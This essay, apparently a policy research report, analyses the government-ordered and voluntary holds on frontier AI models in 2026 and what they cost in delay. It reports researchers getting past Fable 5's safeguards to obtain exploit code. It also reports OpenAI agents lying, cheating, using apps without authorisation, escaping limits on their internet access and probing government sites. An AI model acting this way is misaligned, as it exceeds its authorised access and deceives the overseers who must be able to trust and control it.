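At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received a directive from the Commerce Department to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the directive gave no details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

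The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an official who told Axios that the administration had first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. *AI #173* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that officials complained that Amodei hadn't taken the problem seriously enough when they called him. Anthropic's staff met the administration in Washington on Monday, June 15.

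On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the classifier also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests, which then go to Opus 4.8. This made Fable 5 slightly less useful to some programmers than it had been before the hold.

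### GPT-5.6

On June 24, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government wanted GPT-5.6 released first to a short list of partners. The government would approve access "customer by customer", according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). The request came out of talks with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and OpenAI complied without a legal order.

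OpenAI opened the model to about 20 partners on June 26. The Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, evaluated it, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Quartz (2026) reported that the administration then approved a broad release, which began on July 9.

We have unusually good evidence of when this model would otherwise have come out. Altman posted on June 26 that OpenAI had been planning an open launch that day, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critical article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress. OpenAI was already supplying the model to customers that day, so it must have been nearly finished, even if the company exaggerated how ready it was.

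### Days lost

| Users | Lost access, or were due to get it | Got access | Days lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 users on Anthropic's own platforms | June 12 | July 1 | 19 |
| Fable 5 users on Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud | June 12 | July 1 or later | At least 19 |
| US organizations approved for Mythos 5 | June 12 | June 26 | 14 |
| Other Mythos 5 partners, including foreign ones | June 12 | After June 30 | More than 18 |
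| Anthropic's foreign employees (both models) | June 12 | June 30 or later | At least 18 |
| GPT-5.6's first partners, about 20 | June 26 | June 26 | 0 |
| Everyone else waiting for GPT-5.6 | June 26 | July 9 | 13 |

When GPT-5.6 came out, Quartz still described Mythos 5 as limited to a narrow set of American organizations, so the remaining Mythos 5 partners probably waited much longer than 18 days.

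How much a lost day mattered depends on which other models users had. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Fable 5 was almost level with GPT-5.5 Pro, which stayed on sale throughout. But *AI #173* reports that, on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Fable 5 was substantially ahead of every model still available. The recent trend on Epoch AI's index is 14 points a year, which amounts to about 0.7 points in 19 days and about 0.5 in 13 days.

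Cyber defenders had fewer substitutes. Mythos had found 23,019 security issues, 6,202 of them of high or critical severity, according to InfoQ (2026). For at least two weeks, a hold meant to protect computer systems from hackers also kept defenders from using the strongest tool for repairing those systems.

### Whether development slowed

Neither hold stopped training. The directive restricted who could use two models, and the request to OpenAI concerned only customers. But the directive also covered Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, as Fortune (2026) also reported, so it restricted internal use at the company. Only that restriction could have slowed research directly.

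Anthropic hasn't published how many of its researchers this affected. If a third of them lost the models and worked a fifth more slowly for 18 days, the company would have lost 18 × 1/3 × 1/5 = 1.2 days of research. The loss would be larger if those researchers had been building directly on Mythos 5 and had to stop, and smaller if they could do most of the same work with Mythos Preview, an earlier model that the directive didn't name.

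Anthropic kept announcing other products. Its *Newsroom* page lists a new model, Claude Sonnet 5, and a workbench for scientists just below the announcement of Fable 5's return. Its next top models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, came out on September 1, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). That was 84 days after Fable 5, while the average gap between Anthropic's flagships earlier in the year was 49 days. Even if the hold had delayed Fable 5.1 by its full 19 days, that would explain only part of the 35-day difference. The 49-day average is also unusually low, because Fable 5 came out just 12 days after Opus 4.8.

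Without the hold, the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 would have been 64 days instead of 77, still longer than any of the company's previous four gaps. It seems unlikely that the hold set back OpenAI's whole program by 13 days and so delayed its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, from August 21 to September 3. OpenAI was dealing with its own security incident in July, and it restricted Astra in August after finding signs of critical hacking ability. Either event explains Astra's release date better than a delay in selling GPT-5.6 does.

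Neither company seems to have disclosed how much revenue it lost. In its prospectus for investors, Anthropic listed the June controls among the government actions that could hurt its business, and warned that similar actions could happen again and cause "significant reputational harm". Business Standard's account of the prospectus, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), includes no figure for the June hold. The 19-day hold fell almost entirely in the second quarter, before Anthropic's growth slowed, and Mowshowitz doesn't include it among his explanations for the slowdown.

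The earlier rough estimate was that newer models add $25 million to $250 million a week for OpenAI. At that rate, 13 days would cost the company between $46 million and $464 million, probably much closer to the lower figure.

A hold could also slow development by frightening investors. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, modeled Anthropic's valuation and listing date during the ban and again after it ended. Its central estimate of the valuation stayed near $1.1 trillion, and its median listing date moved only a few weeks earlier, from December to November. Its low estimate of the valuation changed more, rising from about $627 billion toward $720 billion. These are one forecaster's estimates, but they suggest that investors had more reason to fear a long or repeated ban than the one that happened.

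The settlement may have a more lasting effect on research than the hold. Anthropic promised to assign technical staff to work alongside government testers and to provide a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research, though it didn't say how much. It could otherwise have used those staff and that compute to develop its next model.

### Review and improvised procedure

The hold that made Fable 5 unavailable for 19 days began with a report from another company, not with government testing. At the time, the agencies hadn't yet built the testing process that the executive order called for. In the weeks before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private groups had together spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards. There is no sign that this work delayed anything.

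Some of the 19 days were spent on work that any procedure would have required, namely examining Amazon's findings and training and testing the classifier. Anthropic describes this as about two weeks of work with the government and other partners. Other days were not spent on this work, including the three before the two sides met in Washington and the last five, when Fable 5 stayed offline even though some users had regained Mythos 5, a less protected version of the same model. Those users were vetted, however, and Fable 5's users would not be.

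The use of export controls also made the hold broader. These controls restrict foreigners, and Americans lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an alert from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. A developer with such controls could keep serving Americans during a similar hold, but foreign customers would wait just as long.

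The model also probably didn't need to be offline during the repair. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk that other public models didn't also pose. If Anthropic and Stamos are right, Anthropic could have trained the classifier while customers kept using Fable 5, and improvised procedure caused the whole delay. If officials were right that the flaw was dangerous, perhaps two weeks of the delay were unavoidable. The public evidence favors Anthropic and Stamos, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion and officials may have relied on secret information.

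One official also gave Axios a reason unrelated to repairing Fable 5, saying the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. If the delay was meant to give the government time to do this, a better procedure would not have shortened it. The controls ended two days before the July 2 deadline that the executive order had set for agencies to act on their cyber defenses. That timing is consistent with this explanation, but it is equally consistent with the controls ending because the classifier was finished.

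GPT-5.6 is a clearer case of review causing delay, since CAISI was evaluating the model while the public waited. But the delay came from the review's timing rather than its length. The public would have lost no time if CAISI had finished during the several weeks before June 26 that OpenAI spent attacking and strengthening its own safeguards. Altman told his staff about the request only two days before the planned launch, which suggests that OpenAI had little chance to fit the review into its schedule.

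### How review has worked since

The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August, about when the order's 60 days ran out. It hadn't published the framework as of September 10, according to CBS News. Outsiders therefore don't know how a model passes, or how much of the 30 days the agencies normally use.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have announced another hold like June's for the models it released in September. This is weak evidence that reviews no longer delay releases, because a developer that expects a review can request it before announcing a launch date, and outsiders would then not see any wait.

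Review by one government can also delay review by another. In September the Office of the National Cyber Director asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute until US authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). A senior US official told Politico this was "our policy with every new frontier model". The request covered Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which the companies launched on September 22.

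If US agencies use their full 30 days and the British institute needs eight, as it did for Claude Opus 4.5, testing ends by day 30 if they work in parallel and on day 38 if the British test comes second. In the second case, a developer that was otherwise ready on day 30 must wait eight more days or launch without the British test. In September the companies went ahead with their launches, so testing in sequence reduced independent testing but did not delay release. If a law had required the British test, the same American request would have delayed the launches.

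### The dispute over licensing

Officials justified the holds by citing what the models could do. David Sacks, an investor who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, said Amodei had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". Sacks thought there was some truth in that claim. During the ban, he wrote that the administration wanted Anthropic to fix the problem and return Fable 5 to general release as soon as possible.

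OpenAI accepted the delay, but its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders. Altman was more conciliatory after he received approval, and called the process a "collaborative back and forth". He added that a company that wants broad access for a powerful model needs to be confident in its safety claims.

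Critics of several political leanings concluded that the government had created a licensing system while denying that it had. The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group, complained in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. Transformer called the system arbitrary because officials had acted after the launch and without agreed thresholds. The Center for American Progress saw abuse as the greater danger, since a president could secretly give early access to a favored company or political party.

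Some suspected that the Fable 5 ban was retaliation. The Pentagon had named Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, after the company refused to drop limits on military uses of Claude. The later request to OpenAI makes it less likely that retaliation was the only motive, because officials also held back a company they were on better terms with. But OpenAI got a request before its launch and kept its first 20 customers, while Anthropic got an order after its launch and lost all of its users.

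Many of these critics want the government to be able to block models, but only under powers set by law. Anthropic itself supports a power to stop unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent and "grounded in technical facts". It warned that withdrawing models over every narrow flaw would essentially halt new releases across the industry, since no developer can yet prevent all such flaws. It has begun drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for rating how serious a flaw is, based on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it allows, and how easy it is to find and use. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

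A statute might not shorten holds. A court case could easily outlast a 19-day ban, so the right to sue would help mainly against a long ban. Published criteria would do more to shorten a hold like the one in June, because a developer could gather the evidence before launch and officials could dismiss a minor flaw without taking the model offline.

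## Delays that developers imposed on themselves

In June 2026 the US government kept Anthropic's Fable 5 offline for 19 days. In November Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, although no law required it to. This was one of several safety holds in 2026. In a safety hold, a developer postpones training, internal use or release for a stated safety or security reason.

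OpenAI set a precedent for delaying releases in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it released a small version first and larger ones in stages. It released the full model on November 5, 264 days after the announcement. By then, two researchers from Brown University had published a copy of about the same size, and OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI kept working on larger models and announced GPT-3 in May 2020.

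The table groups the main holds of 2026 by what the developer held back.

| Held back | Developer and model | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | From April 7 | No general release; Fable 5 came out 63 days later |
| Release | OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Due in October | Canceled; GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November |
| Release | Anthropic, new frontier models | Announced November 30 | Unclear |
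| Internal use | Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | February | 24 hours |
| Internal use | OpenAI, Astra | From August 7 | Unclear |
| Internal use | Anthropic, a frontier model | Announced November 30 | Unclear |
| Training | OpenAI, latest models (reinforcement learning) | After a July incident | Two weeks, longer for some work |
| Training | OpenAI, most capable models | Late September to October 1 | Five or six days; up to 11 for one run |
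| Training | Anthropic, next model (pretraining) | November to January | At least six weeks |

### Holds on release

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7 but gave it only to selected partners, mainly for cyber defense, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The public had to wait until June 9 for Fable 5. Anthropic lost sales and user feedback in the meantime, but its researchers could still use Mythos Preview. By June 9, its staff had been using an early version for 105 days.

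Safety may not have been Anthropic's only reason for the narrow release. Serving a large model to millions of people takes a lot of computing power, and later in the year the company was so short of chips that it paid a heavy premium for short-term contracts.

OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to launch the model in October, and the model was expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. On September 28, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behavior.

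*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) described GPT-6.1 as delayed, while *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that OpenAI would not release it. For users it amounted to a delay, because GPT-6.2 Astra arrived in mid-November. They waited about two to six weeks longer for a better Astra, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 would have launched.

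The effect on OpenAI's research is harder to judge. If GPT-6.2 is a repaired version of GPT-6.1, researchers spent those weeks on the repair. If OpenAI was already building GPT-6.2 separately, canceling GPT-6.1 may have freed people to finish GPT-6.2 sooner.

### Holds on internal use and training

OpenAI's holds on training came after its AI agents went beyond their instructions or escaped limits on their internet access. Anthropic says no incident prompted its pretraining hold.

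After the July incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. On August 7 it said it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, and it paused some work on the model (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). The company moved most of the freed chips to other models.

OpenAI explained both decisions on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, summarized the news as a pause in frontier training. OpenAI said it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). OpenAI's wording describes the company as a whole better, because the pauses covered particular kinds of work on particular models.

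The September hold was broader but shorter. OpenAI stopped one training run after an incident on September 20, and by September 26 it had also paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on October 1, after adding safeguards. The September 20 date comes from IANS, which quotes OpenAI's own report. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters report, dates the incident to September 2, which would make the hold seem almost a month long.

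Pretraining may have continued even throughout those few days. The words "with tool-use" could apply to training as well as to inference (running a finished model), and pretraining doesn't involve tools.

Together, the July and September pauses stopped reinforcement learning on OpenAI's most advanced models for about 20 days in roughly three months. If OpenAI lost that much time every quarter and did nothing useful during the pauses, its rate of progress would fall to about 78% of what it was. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied for the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November, well above the earlier trend, so there is no sign of so large a slowdown, although OpenAI might have reached that score sooner without the pauses. OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again as other problems emerge, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon,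 2026).

Anthropic's hold on pretraining is more likely to delay the next gain in capability by the full six weeks, because later stages of training can't begin until pretraining has produced a model. The delay would be shorter if Anthropic would have spent part of that time waiting for chips or data anyway. Researchers can also use the time for smaller experiments, which may improve the eventual run.

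Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He puts the US lead over Chinese models at no more than six to 12 months in most cases, so the hold would use up 12% to 23% of that lead. Six weeks equals about 1.6 points on Epoch AI's trend line.

METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. If so, a six-week delay would hold back about as much progress as a 12-week delay would have a year earlier. The delay would lower the rate of later progress only if Anthropic repeated it for every generation of models.

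### Three holds and one headline

Much of the press reported the pretraining hold as a delayed release. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, described three separate holds:

- **Pretraining:** Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that a model learns in training.
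- **General release:** It paused the release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse, which pushed back some launches.
- **Internal use:** It limited its staff's use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

The six-week pause applies only to pretraining, as the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) shows. But *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that Anthropic was pausing the release of its latest model, giving researchers six more weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Nolan also described a pause in the release of Anthropic's next model in her headline, but correctly added in her first paragraph that the company had pushed back training.

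CNN's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) led with the hold on general release, which is only one of the three holds. The Associated Press mentioned training in its headline, as did Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

Anthropic had not begun pretraining the model it put on hold for six weeks, though someone who read only Johnson's headline might think it was keeping a finished model from customers. Holding back a finished model would delay its release but have little effect on research. In this case, any development delay has already begun, but customers won't notice the hold until the date when the model would otherwise have come out, probably months from now. The delay could grow, because Amodei said Anthropic would extend the hold if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by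 January.

### What the holds have cost so far

The most visible cost is staff time. Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference. More than 100 others are now following them, including several senior leaders. If the total is 150 people, their pay for six weeks at the $595 an hour estimated earlier is about $21 million, or about 19 times the highest estimate of the first-year cost of complying with New York's RAISE Act.

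Anthropic would have paid these people anyway, but it lost the work they would otherwise have done. That loss could outlast the pretraining hold, since the first group moved indefinitely. Suppose 1,500 people build Anthropic's models and progress is proportional to their number. Moving 150 of them would slow the work by 10%, losing about 36 days of progress over a year, almost as much as the hold. The true figure could easily be smaller, because AI agents now do much of the work, chips are often scarcer than people, and some safety work makes models more useful.

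Idle chips could cost far more than staff. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of spending, leaving a tenth of its computing unused for six weeks would waste at least $420 million, though the company could instead use the chips to serve customers or improve existing models.

Competitors did not wait for OpenAI's hold on GPT-6.1 to end, and may have taken advantage of it. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9, six weeks after OpenAI announced the hold, and briefly led Epoch AI's index alone. Google released several Gemini 4 models that fall. By early December no rival appeared to have adopted a pretraining hold like Anthropic's, although Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that OpenAI also wants to pace development.

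Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement and closed up 15.9%, at $106.45. This is weak evidence that investors expected the hold to do Anthropic little harm, because the company had been listed for only 11 days and other news was circulating. Nolan reports weekend rumors, which Anthropic hadn't confirmed, that it had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Investors may also have taken the hold as a sign that the next model would be very powerful. Still, the shares probably wouldn't have risen so much if investors had expected the six-week hold to make Anthropic lose its position.

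Neither company has published results for the last quarter of 2026, so we don't yet know how these holds affected revenue.

### Anthropic's weaker promise to pause

In February 2026, nine months before the pretraining hold, Anthropic weakened its commitment to this kind of pause. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, had required it to pause training if a model's dangerous abilities outran the company's safeguards. Under the revised policy, Anthropic would consider delaying development if it believed both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised regular public reports on risk and a published plan for improving its safeguards.

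Anthropic's main reason was competition. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that Anthropic wouldn't help anyone by stopping training while its rivals went ahead. The company argued that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also found that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards without help from governments, which had moved slowly.

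Fudan University describes a report that makes a similar case about pauses in general, arguing that a laboratory that stops alone falls behind technically and commercially without achieving its broader safety aims. The argument is stronger against an indefinite pause than against a six-week hold, which a leading company can survive. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called for slower capability gains so that work on preventing risks could keep up.

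Anthropic may have had another reason to soften its promise to pause, one it didn't state. California's SB 53 had taken effect less than two months earlier and allowed the state to fine a large developer for breaking commitments in its published framework, so promising to pause now carried a financial risk. If other companies respond in the same way, enforcing voluntary promises could lead developers to make fewer of them.

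The November hold shows that Anthropic could pause without its old promise. But without that promise, Anthropic can also more easily decide not to pause next time, when waiting might hurt it more.

### Whether the reasons are sincere

More than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, had already called for an international effort to pace AI development. Critics objected that the companies were asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves, according to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief. The pretraining hold partly addresses that objection but has raised other doubts.

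On the forum LessWrong, a commenter, Archimedes, asked whether the hold was "safety-washing". Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one group of models and planned to spend the next weeks on their later training anyway. This is plausible because Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 on November 9, and the hold runs through Christmas and the New Year, when many staff are away. If Anthropic would not have started its next run until mid-December, for example, a hold until early January delays it by about three weeks instead of six.

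Another commenter, Heather A. Cam, pointed out that the six weeks would end near the start of the new Congress, which Amodei wants to pass new AI laws. Anthropic also had its reputation to repair. Nolan reports that a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared Anthropic was not a safe lab, and that more than 100 people protested outside its offices on the day its shares began trading. A public pause was a good way to answer these critics. The delay could still be real and useful even if Anthropic had these motives.

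Defenders replied that the hold was only one of several expensive steps. RogerDearnaley, also on LessWrong, cited researchers being moved to safety work and the investment in protecting model weights. He added that OpenAI had slowed by about as much that autumn because of its own safety problems. That estimate seems too high for training, since OpenAI's September hold lasted at most 11 days, but closer for releases if GPT-6.1 would otherwise have launched in early October.

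Other replies concerned the risk of being caught. One commenter argued that faking a pause would lose trust for very little gain, and another expected that someone inside the company would expose it. A fake pause could also bring legal trouble, because SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, and a listed company that misleads investors can be sued. Anthropic would therefore be foolish to announce a hold and secretly start the run. Describing a gap that was already partly planned as a sacrifice would be much safer, because outsiders can't see the original schedule.

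Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz sees a more mixed record, in which Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at its own short-term expense, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is forced to act by circumstances in ways that outsiders may not notice.

Anthropic has let staff from METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture work inside the company with what Amodei calls "employee-like access". If they can see training plans from before the hold, they could determine how much later the run started and whether the new safeguards caused the delay. Without such access, the public often has to wait for the company's account. For example, OpenAI resumed training on October 1, but Reuters did not report the company's statement about it until October 23.

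Even sincere voluntary holds would be better evidence about the companies than about compulsory holds. They show that useful safety work can take anywhere from a few days to more than a month, and that rich developers can absorb the delay. But developers choose when to hold, and they are more likely to do so just after releasing a model or when rivals are also slowing down. A regulator might impose a hold of the same length in the middle of a training run or a week before a launch, when it would be more disruptive. Developers that couldn't absorb a delay probably didn't announce holds, so they are missing from the evidence.

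### Whether a law would have added delay

A law requiring the same safeguards would not have lengthened a delay that a company was going to impose on itself anyway, but it could have delayed a competitor that wasn't planning to wait.

Suppose two developers each need six weeks of security work before they can safely begin pretraining. One would do the work voluntarily, and the other would start training without it. The table shows how much later than planned each would start under four versions of a law.

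| What the law requires | Added delay for the developer that would wait anyway | Added delay for the developer that would not |
|---|---|---|
| The same six weeks of work | None | 6 weeks |
| Stricter safeguards that take eight weeks | 2 weeks | 8 weeks |
| The same six weeks of work, then a three-week official review | 3 weeks | 9 weeks |
| The same work, announced early enough to finish it beforehand | Up to 6 weeks saved | None |

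The difference in the last row comes from early notice. Anthropic decided "recently" that it needed a higher standard of security and alignment for its next generation of models, and then had to delay training to reach it. If a law had set that standard a year earlier, the company could have done much of the work while it was training and selling the previous generation. But some security work has to wait for the new model or data center, so early notice might save less than six weeks.

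The same reasoning applies to OpenAI's September hold. OpenAI had assumed that its models couldn't reach the live internet during training, and it stopped work when it learned they could. If a rule had required OpenAI to test its network restrictions before training, the test might have revealed the gap earlier and avoided the pause. An official inspection that missed the gap would have added time without preventing the pause.

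GPT-6.1 Astra is a harder case for legislators. OpenAI had set its own standard after weighing persistence against unauthorized behavior, so it could decide that the model fell short. A law would need a standard that a regulator could apply to every developer. A standard lower than OpenAI's would not have delayed GPT-6.1 any further, while a higher one might also have delayed GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had judged safe enough to release less than four weeks earlier.

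## Legal uncertainty and liability as causes of delay

Estimates of compliance costs are based on hours of work and exclude the days a finished model might wait because nobody at the company knows whether releasing it would be legal. If a lawyer spends two hours reading a risk assessment and then refuses to approve it, the estimate would include only those two hours, even though the launch could slip by three weeks. A critic could therefore accept every cost estimate for the California, New York and EU rules and still argue that the rules delay releases.

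### From a vague duty to a late release

Suppose a company has promised in its safety framework to release a model only if its safeguards against biological weapons misuse are "adequate". In the final test, the safeguards block 97% of dangerous requests. The engineers think that is good enough, but the company's lawyer finds no court decision or official guidance that defines "adequate". She asks for another round of tests, partly so that the company can later prove it was careful. The new tests take a week and show a slightly lower block rate, so she passes the decision to a senior executive. If he is still unsure, he can postpone the launch, switch off the feature that caused the doubt, exclude some countries or customers, or cancel the release.

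A company can't easily recover a week lost to legal review, because lawyers can't approve test results before they exist. Their review comes at the end of the critical path, where there is little slack. The review delays research less, because engineers can keep using the model in the meantime.

According to ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025), a law firm's guide, SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and security details from their public documents, so legal teams have to work out which test results they can safely withhold. Heavy redaction makes the disclosure less useful, and a misleading disclosure could make the company liable.

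A vague rule can also make a launch easier, because a company may interpret it in its own favor. Whether it does so depends largely on how serious the consequences of a mistake are.

### What a mistake would cost

| Source of liability | Largest penalty | Who can bring the case |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | $1 million per violation | State attorney general |
| RAISE Act (New York) | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | State attorney general |
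| EU rules for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |
| Ordinary negligence law | No fixed limit; damages depend on the harm | People who suffer the harm |

In California, a large developer can be fined for failing to publish a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident or breaking its own framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). The amount depends on the severity of the violation. According to the California State Assembly analysis, the bill originally allowed fines of up to $10 million, and legislators also added an exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith. New York can charge another $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement, but the Act gives private citizens no right to sue, according to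 *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. An article in the New York Law Journal (2025) called the financial stakes in New York "modest".

A simple calculation shows when a fine would be worth waiting to avoid. Let L be the fine, Δp the amount by which waiting reduces the chance of having to pay it, g the income lost per day of waiting, and d the number of days. A company that cared only about money would wait if

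Δp × L > g × d.

A week's delay to a flagship model would cost OpenAI between $25 million and $250 million in revenue, according to the earlier rough estimate. The maximum fine is $1 million, so a week's delay wouldn't be worthwhile even if it prevented a certain violation. The company would have to expect the delay to prevent at least 25 maximum fines.

The EU's fines are large enough that they could justify a delay. OpenAI earns about $40 billion a year at its third-quarter rate, so the maximum fine of 3% of revenue would be $1.2 billion. Waiting a week would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of that fine by about two percentage points under the lower estimate of lost revenue, or 21 points under the higher one.

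However, regulators seldom impose the maximum fine. The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, allows fines of up to 4% of annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) cites a count of 1,054 fines by April 2022, totalling just over €1.6 billion, or about €1.5 million each on average. WhatsApp alone had to pay €225 million, and a leading AI developer would have more reason to fear a fine like that than an average one.

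Violating California's SB 53 could worry a company's lawyers even if the fine is small. If the company broke its own framework shortly before a disaster, the victims' lawyers could use the violation as evidence of negligence, and the damages could be thousands of times the fine. This is the most plausible way for the law to make a company hold back a model, but the legal risk comes mainly from negligence law, which applied before SB 53 existed.

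### SB 1047's duty of reasonable care

Negligence was central to the dispute over SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required developers to take "reasonable care" to avoid critical harms, meaning certain kinds of mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The attorney general could have sought damages if a developer's failure to take such care caused one of these harms. According to ZwillGen, the bill also included penalties based on a percentage of computing costs.

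Critics feared this duty because nobody could say in advance how much care was enough. A court would probably decide after a disaster, when the missed warning looked obvious. Even the essay *SB 1047*, which defended the bill, accepted that there were no bright lines and that it was partly unclear how to meet the bill's requirement to follow existing standards and industry best practices. Dean W. Ball, who opposed the bill, argued in Hyperdimensional's *The Timing of AI Regulation* that legislators should wait for evidence of catastrophic risk so that they could aim the law more precisely at the most likely dangers.

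Supporters replied that reasonable care was a familiar standard and didn't require developers to guarantee safety or take every conceivable precaution. Negligence law already made companies pay for harm they could have prevented with reasonable care. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) leaves open whether SB 1047 would have created a new duty or only written an existing one into statute more concretely.

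The supporters' reply is mostly right, but part of the concern remains. In an ordinary negligence case, a developer could argue that it owed no duty to the victims of a crime committed by one of its users. SB 1047 would have made that defense harder and given the case to an attorney general with more resources than most victims. These changes would have made a developer more likely to lose, but they would also have made the law clearer.

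Developers' behavior is also evidence against the critics. Developers have always released models under a vague negligence standard with no limit on damages, and by 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing flagship models about every seven weeks. If vague, unlimited liability were enough to delay launches, it should have done so already. However, companies may feel safe only because no court has yet made one pay for a catastrophe, and their lawyers could become much more cautious after the first such judgment.

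The caution that liability can produce is also limited, because a company can't pay more than it has. Once damages would bankrupt a company, larger damages give it no further financial reason to wait. Anthropic told investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

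### What companies and their lawyers report

Lawyers at frontier developers could provide the best direct evidence by saying which launches they had held up and why. No interviews with them about this seem to have been published, and they usually can't discuss their advice.

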